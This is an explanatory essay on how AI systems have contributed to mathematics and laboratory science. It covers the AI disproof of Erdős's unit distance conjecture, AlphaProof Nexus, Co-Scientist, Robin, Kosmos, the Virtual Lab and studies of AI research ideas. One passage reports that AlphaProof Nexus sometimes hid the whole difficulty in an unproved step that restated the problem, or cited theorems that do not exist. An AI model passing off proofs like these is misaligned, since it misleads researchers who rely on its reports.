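In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

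A grid has more pairs of points at some other distances. In a large grid, a typical point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1, which gives about 8n pairs.

The number 65 works well because of how it factorises. Mathematicians can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes split into two factors among them:

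5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Taking one factor from each line gives four products, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each lies √65 from the origin. Quarter-turns of the grid about the origin give four versions of each, for a total of 16 points.

Adding another prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. Including 17 gives 32 neighbours at a distance of √1,105, or about 33. But the grid has to be wide compared with this distance, or many points' neighbours would fall outside it. The primes also get larger, so each doubling needs a bigger expansion of the grid than the one before.

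Erdős showed that the best grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, because log log n increases without limit, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement could beat n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Sawin (2026) showed in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* that δ can be 0.014. Tao (2026) reports in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* that mathematicians had raised it to about 0.036 by July. Even with this larger δ, comparing only the main terms of the two formulas, the new arrangements overtake the grid only once n has about 100 million digits, so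 their importance is theoretical.

### Richer number systems

The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A system has degree D if each of its numbers has D coordinates. The Gaussian integers have degree 2, and numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3 have degree 4. A prime can split into more factors in a larger system. For instance, 13 has two prime factors in the Gaussian integers but four in the degree 4 system.

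Tao gives a rough calculation of what this gains. Multiply t ordinary primes, each of about size T, and suppose that each one splits into D factors. These form D/2 mirror-image pairs, like 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from every pair gives:

neighbours per point ≈ 2^(Dt/2)

points needed: n ≈ T^(Dt/2)

neighbours per point ≈ n^(log 2 / log T)

The exponent in the last line depends only on T. Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes, so T had to grow and the gain shrank. The new construction uses a fixed set of primes and lets the degree grow, so T stays the same and the gain doesn't shrink.

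Numbers with many coordinates don't form a neat grid in the plane, so the proof treats them as a grid in a space of many dimensions. It takes only the points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane, like shadows. It uses number systems in which a number that has size 1 in one such projection has size 1 in all of them.

Two problems could cancel the gain. First, in larger systems a number may factorise in more than one way, and then some choices of factors don't correspond to any actual number. The proof sorts the choices into classes. If there are few classes, at least one contains many choices, and comparing these produces actual numbers of size 1. Second, the grid points could become too sparse as the degree rises. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to construct infinite sequences of number systems that avoid this.

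Most of the proof's other parts already existed too. Sawin notes that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument on a different problem. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout such a sequence. Other mathematicians had used these sequences to design codes and pack spheres. The proof therefore recombined existing knowledge. How distant its parts were depends on the measure. Erdős's own grid already relied on number theory, but few people who worked on the problem would have needed these sequences.

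### Who checked the proof

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Two of its researchers checked the proof and then asked outside mathematicians to check it.

Nine of them published a shorter version, with their own reflections, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, writes that the original proof was completely valid, though people had since improved it considerably. Other contributors have since translated the disproof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on such translation, cites their work.

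The proof is therefore about as secure as a new result can be, but we can learn much less from it about how often such models succeed. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, points out that the result doesn't show all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many problems in the collection the model failed to solve.

### Why people had missed it

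Bloom argues that a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once to find the construction:

- They spent significant time on the problem.
- They seriously tried to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
- They thought it worthwhile to extend his construction to other number systems, and were willing to explore these at length.
- They knew enough class field theory, the branch of number theory behind these sequences, to recognise that it could supply the systems they needed.

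Bloom thinks the model met all four conditions. Only one of them, knowing class field theory, clearly depends on breadth of knowledge. The other three mostly concern attention, belief and patience.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience supports Bloom's analysis. Tsimerman, a number theorist, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He knew both fields and was trying to disprove the conjecture, but he didn't pursue the approach that worked.

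Sawin explains why stopping was reasonable. The natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to pick one larger number system and take more and more of its points. His calculation shows that every such system gives the same main estimate as Erdős's grid. A mathematician who tried a few systems would see no improvement from one to the next, and so would have no reason to try a sequence of them.

The model seems to have hesitated at the same step. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* describes attempts with roots of unity, finite fields and graph colouring, among other approaches. Early on, the model considered letting the degree grow, but concluded that "the point set size pays for it". It returned to the idea several pages later, after noting that "Number fields deserve a closer look". Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that most of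 the model's effort went into looking for a counterexample. OpenAI's document is a rewritten summary, so it is only rough evidence of how the model found the connection.

Specialisation was also part of the explanation. Wood and Shankar are number theorists, and neither had heard of the problem before seeing the solution. Timothy Gowers, who works in combinatorics, had thought about it a little but never considered trying to disprove it. He says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Daniel Litt suggests that if the missing ideas came from unfamiliar areas, the incentives to specialise have deprived mathematics of some good work.

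Gowers credits AI with two advantages, encyclopaedic knowledge and less need to worry about wasting time. The model had both, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished, and this applies to all these explanations.

### What two specialists would have needed

Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine, if asked for a counterexample a month earlier, would have found one in about the time the nine spent studying the model's solution. But she says nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group without that solution. No one can test her estimate now, but it suggests that one person didn't need to have all the knowledge.

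The shortened proof shows what a geometer and a number theorist would have had to tell each other, because it has two nearly separate halves. The geometric half shows that a suitable grid in many dimensions produces a good set of points in the plane. It describes the grid by two main numbers. In a grid with f complex dimensions, at least u^f of the points must have size 1 in every projection, while v measures how sparse the grid is. The argument works if u, v and the minimum spacing of the points stay fixed as f grows, and if:

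u > 36v/π

This is roughly u > 11.5v. The other half uses number theory to supply such grids. A geometer could have sent this requirement to a number theorist in a short message, and the number theorist could have met it mostly with published theorems.

Writing that message would have been most of the discovery, because the geometer would have had to doubt the conjecture and look for points in the plane using grids in more and more dimensions. It would have been more natural to ask whether some other number system does better than the Gaussian integers. By Sawin's calculation, a number theorist who considered each system separately would have correctly answered no, and the conversation could easily have ended there.

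Two linked specialist systems would face the same difficulty. A program that linked them by matching terms would find "lattice", the usual word for such a grid, in both literatures, but also in thousands of irrelevant papers. The specialists would need to exchange information about why a proposal failed and how to change it, and something would have to keep them working on the proposal after it was first rejected. If a general language model did this, the system would again rely on broad knowledge, this time in the component linking the specialists.

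Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and how long those hints would be. One hint is to look for a counterexample. Sawin suggests another: try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He thinks this would have helped a great deal, but that finishing the proof would probably still have been harder than an exercise. Gowers suspects that all the hints together would be fairly short.

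The case shows that one general model can make such a connection without being told which field to look in. It doesn't show that linked specialists could not, because nobody gave them the same problem. Tsimerman had both kinds of knowledge, and that was not enough for him to make the connection.

### How quickly others used the connection

Mathematicians extended the connection within days of learning about it. Before the end of May, *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) used number systems of growing degree to disprove another conjecture associated with Erdős.

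The sum-product conjecture concerns how many different results you get by adding or multiplying pairs from a set of numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 give 19 different sums and 42 products, while the ten powers of two from 1 to 512 give 55 sums and 19 products. Erdős conjectured that for a large set of N numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to N². Bloom and colleagues constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts stay below N^(2−c), where c is a tiny fixed positive number. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers.

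They say that the OpenAI result inspired them to return to the problem, but that the main ideas were almost entirely human. An AI model suggested a short proof of one lemma. Their proof needed far less number theory than the unit distance proof.

In July, *The Minkowski Grid Has Robustly Many Repeated Distances* (Lee, Pohoata and Zhu, 2026) confirmed a conjecture Erdős made in 1980. It gives sets of n points in which every fairly large subset contains an isosceles triangle. Sungchul Lee had earlier used ChatGPT to find a related result on repeated distances. *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) has since applied similar ideas in harmonic analysis, which grew out of the study of waves.

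This speed suggests that the connection was harder to find than to use. Similarly, the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments could solve the tumour problem once they had a hint. However, Bloom and Sawin had just been checking the original proof, so they were unusually well prepared.

Tao also describes an easier route. With the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, someone found a construction that adds the square roots of many ordinary primes to the Gaussian integers. It gives about n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs, which is more than the grid gives but doesn't refute the conjecture that the exponent tends to 1. Tao can imagine a person or an AI finding this version first, as a fairly natural modification of Erdős's grid, and reaching OpenAI's result later. If so, a series of small steps might have replaced the long jump between fields, although whoever found the easier construction already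 knew of OpenAI's result.

### Google DeepMind's proofs of other Erdős problems

Another project from the same month suggests that an AI can also solve open problems without such a distant connection. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

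One of these problems was to find an infinite set of whole numbers, not too sparse, in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. The system built the set in blocks, combining a classical theorem about remainders with sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers. Most of the nine proofs also combine tools from combinatorics and number theory, the usual tools for such problems, though some still needed clever constructions.

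The full system is an example of linking, because a general language model plans the proof and can send parts of it to AlphaProof, a specialist trained to prove theorems in Lean. A simpler version without AlphaProof, in which the language model only received error messages from Lean, also solved all nine problems but cost more to run on the harder ones. The researchers compared the two versions only on problems that the full system had already solved, so the comparison can't show whether they would do equally well on the rest.

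The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopaedia of number sequences. This is less impressive than it sounds. *OEIS Open* (2026), which reuses the collection as a test for language models, warns that most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. The encyclopaedia entries for 47% of them list no links or references.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at failed attempts. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem, or relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist. Lean caught these errors automatically, but it can't check whether a formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In two of the Erdős problems, "density" was ambiguous, and the system proved an unintended version before people corrected the wording.

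### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the collection and describes it as manuscripts together with Lean formalisations. Anyone can run the Lean files to check the proofs they cover, but people still have to confirm that the formal statements match the intended ones. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

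A Lean check also doesn't show whether a proof joins distant fields. To judge that, experts have to read each proof and trace where its parts came from, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance problem. Until they do, the size of the collection is weak evidence of how many such connections it contains.

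## What general and linked AI systems have found in the laboratory sciences

Testing an idea in biology may take months of laboratory work, so many fewer AI proposals have been properly tested in the laboratory sciences than in mathematics. It is also harder to tell whether the AI or the scientists found a connection, because the scientists usually chose the question and picked which answers to try.

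### Co-Scientist and the liver drugs

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Gemini, the company's general language model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise and rank them, and the system then revises the best ones. All the agents use the same model, so Co-Scientist is closer to a general system than to a set of linked specialists.

Gary Peltz, who studies liver disease at Stanford, asked the AI system Co-Scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. It suggested targeting proteins that control which genes are active, and he tested drugs that do this on small clusters of human liver tissue. According to Google DeepMind (2026), two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked fibrosis, while neither of the two Peltz had picked himself did. The best was the cancer drug vorinostat, which blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead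 to scarring.

Five drugs are too few to show whether Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five, both would have been Co-Scientist's choices 30% of the time. The experiment also used tissue in a dish, and many drugs that work there fail in patients. The same caution applies to Co-Scientist's suggestions for leukaemia, which inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory after scientists had chosen the most promising ones.

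The idea was not entirely new either. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post and so a weak source, relays the criticism that people had already studied the drugs for liver fibrosis. Google DeepMind partly concedes this, describing one of the two successful drugs as linked to the disease in only a handful of papers. Finding a neglected paper is useful, but it differs from what Swanson did, which was to connect two separate literatures.

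### What the systems had been told

Co-Scientist's most famous result raises the same problem. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI travels inside a protein shell but needs a tail to enter a new cell. It takes the tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached very different species of bacteria. Their experiments suggested that cf-PICIs can use tails from many kinds of phage.

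Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that the team deliberately gave Co-Scientist a question they had already explored in unpublished experiments. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system had received "only minimal background information".

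The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* stressed that the hypothesis had not appeared in print. New Scientist then reported that Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the same team about how these elements take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

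Both reports can be right, because the full hypothesis was unpublished but most of its parts were in print. The remaining step was to drop a limit that the team had wrongly assumed. That was a real inference, and the researchers themselves took years to make it. But it stayed within one small specialty, so it is poor evidence about whether AI can join distant fields. Comparing the system's two days with the team's decade is also unfair, because the team spent much of that decade on experiments and on working out what to ask.

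Credit would be harder to assign if scientists had given a model their own unpublished findings. Suppose an AI company says its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a university group replies that it had studied the system for years and shared its results with the model. The people using the model may then have supplied the connection. A full record of what they typed, and when, would help more in deciding who supplied it than further experiments on the enzymes, which could only show whether the finding was correct.

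### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, an AI system built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, combines agents that read papers with an agent that analyses data. *Robin* (2025), by Ali Ghareeb and colleagues, describes using it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells and gave Robin the results. One that worked was a ROCK inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme involved in the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed an experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and a second set of drugs. Among these it found ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

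Robin linked ripasudil to dry macular degeneration without anyone naming the drug, but the ideas it connected were closely related. Ripasudil was already an eye drug, and researchers had linked ROCK to macular degeneration by 2015. Nobody gave the drug to patients with the dry form as part of this work, so Robin had found only a candidate treatment. Robin's general language models made the link, while the specialist contributions came from the papers, the laboratory and standard programs for analysing genetic data.

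Some of the same researchers later built Kosmos at Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal and runs for up to 12 hours. Many copies of a data-analysis agent and a literature agent write what they find into a shared record, which the system uses to decide what to do next. Linked specialist systems would need an interface like this record.

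Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from its reports, as they describe in *Kosmos* (2025). The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate overall, but the figure depended heavily on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of several findings | 57.9% |

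Kosmos was therefore least reliable at putting findings together, the step that matters most for recombining knowledge. A conclusion that depends on two such syntheses will hold only about a third of the time if their errors are independent. Three of the seven discoveries that its developers highlight repeated findings that scientists had already made. This is a sensible way to test the system, but only the other four are new claims, and they rest largely on the analysis of existing data.

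### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab, from James Zou's group at Stanford, is the clearest example of a general model linked to specialist tools. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), the group asked agents built on GPT-4o to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. One agent acted as the principal investigator, others acted as an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, and a critic looked for mistakes.

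The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies and wrote a pipeline that joined three existing programs:

1. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggests mutations that look plausible.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how the mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta estimates how tightly the two would bind.

The pipeline combined the three programs' scores into a weighted sum, kept the best mutants and repeated the process, producing 92 designs. When researchers made them, cells produced more than 90% as soluble proteins, and two bound better to newer variants while still binding to the original virus. That success rate, about one in 46, is respectable for a first attempt. The researchers measured only binding, not protection against infection.

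GPT-4o could not have predicted those structures by itself, and none of the three programs could have processed the request. Because the expertise in protein science sat in separate programs, a developer could replace AlphaFold-Multimer with a better one without retraining GPT-4o. GPT-4o was needed only to design the pipeline, which then passed numbers between the narrow programs without a language model judging each mutant. But protein designers were already using these tools together, so GPT-4o repeated a familiar combination rather than discovering a new one.

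### AlphaFold and the people who use it

AlphaFold shows what a specialist system can do when scientists supply the links. To find out how sperm attach to eggs, Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and its collaborators used AlphaFold-Multimer to predict which sperm proteins fit together. It identified TMEM81 as the missing partner of two known proteins. *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (2024) then showed that male fish and mice without TMEM81 were infertile or nearly so. Biologists supplied the knowledge of fertilisation that the program lacked, by turning their question into one about protein shapes and recognising what the answer meant.

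An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind cites, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that these tended to be less like known ones. The tool therefore seems to have encouraged experiments rather than replaced them, and to have led researchers to study less familiar structures. But laboratories that adopt a new tool early may be growing faster anyway, and finding novel protein structures does not show that researchers connected distant fields.

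A narrow system can sometimes find a surprising use for a known compound without human help at that step. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used data on 2,335 molecules to train a neural network to predict whether a molecule would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. The group tested 99 of the top-ranked molecules, and 51 stopped the bacterium from growing. One of the 51, which the group named halicin, had been under study as a diabetes drug.

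The network that identified halicin had no information about diabetes and only looked for molecular structures that resembled effective ones, though a historian could call the discovery a recombination of diabetes research and microbiology. This suggests that some discoveries that look like links between fields need only one field and a long list of candidates. This approach works when a single measurable question, such as whether bacteria grow, applies to both fields.

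### Whether AI makes science more novel

Individual successes can't show how AI affects research in general. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, in a sample of over a million published between 2004 and 2024. It counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited, and measured novelty either by unusual combinations of earlier work or by new phrases.

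Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity. If about 10% of other papers reach that level, between 15% and 20% of AI papers do. Researchers who applied an existing model to their problem had the largest gains in unusual combinations, while those who adapted a model to the problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts.

Some of the gain in unusual combinations may be an artefact. A biologist who applies a neural network will usually cite a computer science paper, which makes her references look unusual even if the biology is routine. The study also included only papers with a ten-year citation count, so most of them presumably predate today's language models.

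The Nature study described earlier linked AI use to a narrower range of topics, but the two findings are compatible. Individual papers can combine their sources in an unusual way even if many of them make the same combination, for example by applying the same kind of neural network to whichever problems have plenty of data. Ding and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Proposals written with AI help were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

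All of these are correlations. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported stronger evidence, from a randomised experiment, but in 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data. The paper reported that 1,018 scientists at a company discovered 44% more materials after the randomised introduction of an AI tool. This figure still circulates, but it is not reliable.

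### Ideas judged on paper and in practice

Experiments on research ideas give cleaner comparisons. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 experts in language technology to write research proposals and had a language model write others on the same topics. Another program put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing which were the model's. The model's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the experts' scored 4.84.

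In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the three then tested whether the ideas worked. 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on every measure. The model's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

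The trials used a 2024 model and covered a single field, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are better evidence about evaluation. Experts who read proposals without trying them out overrated the model's ideas in particular, and a program acting as Branwen's critic could easily make the same mistake.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct, so the narrowing of topics also occurred within a single model.

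Developers can train a model to combine sources better. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that had built on both. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. A small open model averaged 4.75, about the same as Google's far larger Gemini 3 Pro. After training on this task, the small model scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. It was trained only on papers about language, but it also improved in fields such as physics and economics.

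This suggests that combining is a skill that models can practise, as Kokotajlo argued. But He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately left out the problem of choosing which papers to combine. They used pairs of sources that other researchers had already combined, which a language model identified by reading each finished paper.

### A warning from "dreaming"

Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026), in *Discovery by Dreaming*, tried to automate this choice too, using a process much like Branwen's daydreaming loop. Their program puts claims from different fields side by side and asks a language model to find a shared mechanism. They conclude that mixing fields produces discoveries while rehearsing one field does not, but the preprint's own checks give good reasons for caution.

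In one check, a language model judged whether proposed connections between fields were genuine. It accepted 46.7% of connections between related fields, but also 44.0% of those between fields that were supposed to be unrelated. The "unrelated" fields turned out to belong to the same broader disciplines, and the model was accepting connections because of this overlap. For pairs with nothing in common, such as medieval history and the motion of galaxies, the acceptance rate fell to 8.9%.

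Zahn and colleagues treat the drop as support for their method, because real connections did much better than absurd ones. The 44.0% is more worrying, because the judge could hardly tell real connections from plausible false ones. Scientists need to make that distinction in practice, whereas they can reject a link between medieval history and galaxies without help.

Their other evidence is also weak. Fine-tuning on mixed material improved one 8-billion-parameter model by 5.64 percentage points, but it made another small model worse and did not improve models with 70 billion parameters or more. The researchers withdrew several of their earlier results and admit that the language model may have memorised the historical breakthroughs it seemed to rediscover. None of the connections led to a laboratory experiment.

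### Can the linker be narrow?

In Co-Scientist, Robin, Kosmos and the Virtual Lab, a general language model proposed the links or built the system that did. The Virtual Lab's depth came from separate programs, which shows that one model need not contain all the specialist knowledge. These cases don't show whether the system that proposes the links has to be general. Their developers used general models because these were available and could read papers, not because they had tried narrow ones and seen them fail.

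The best evidence on narrow linkers comes from Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*. They looked for research ideas that make sense but that scientists are unlikely to think of. A language model first broke 16,068 papers about language models into reusable ideas, which a program grouped into 273 "atoms", such as a training method or a way of testing. Two small networks then scored every possible set of three atoms. One measures coherence, or how likely the atoms are to occur together in a paper. The other measures availability, or how close the set is to what some group of existing authors works on. The final score is:

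score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Coherence and unavailability are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and β sets how strongly the search favours neglected ideas. With β at 0.7, a conventional set with a coherence of 2 and an unavailability of −1 scores −0.1. A more unusual set with a coherence of 0.5 and an unavailability of 1.5 scores 1.2, so the program ranks it higher.

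The networks scored all 3.35 million sets of atoms in under 15 minutes. A general language model was used again only after this scoring, to write up the best sets as proposals. The 300 resulting ideas were equivalent to about 225 completely different ones. When the language model Claude chose 300 sets in separate attempts, they were equivalent to only about 57.

Ten raters gave the two methods' ideas the same average score, 4.03, and gave ideas from random sets of atoms 3.75, so a model that writes well can apparently make almost any combination sound reasonable. An automated system then carried out ten ideas from each source, and another model compared the reports. The random ideas did far worse in this test, with an average rank at the 30th percentile, compared with the 63rd for the networks' choices and the 57th for Claude's. As in the trials with human experts, carrying out the ideas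 revealed differences that raters had missed when reading them.

Artiles and colleagues also trained the networks only on papers from before 2025 and checked their predictions against that year's papers. With β at 0, the top 10,000 sets, under 1% of the total, included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025, compared with 21 expected by chance. But only 29 of the 762 were new, compared with 12 expected by chance. The rest had already appeared in earlier papers. Raising β to 0.4 increased the number of new combinations to 40 but reduced the total number found.

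In this setting, small networks can therefore choose combinations at least as well as a general model. However, all the papers came from one field, the human ratings covered only ten ideas per method, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools. A general model still supplied the vocabulary, as expected from the earlier argument about interfaces.

Extending the method to distant fields would be harder than adding more atoms, because the coherence network learns from what scientists have already combined. In 1980 it would probably have given a low score to combining radar's pulse stretching with laser amplifiers, which Mourou and Strickland achieved in 1985. Raising β would have favoured thousands of worthless pairs along with that valuable one. A fair test of a narrow linker against a general model would give both the same specialist tools and the same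 unsolved laboratory problem, then fund experiments on the best proposals from each.
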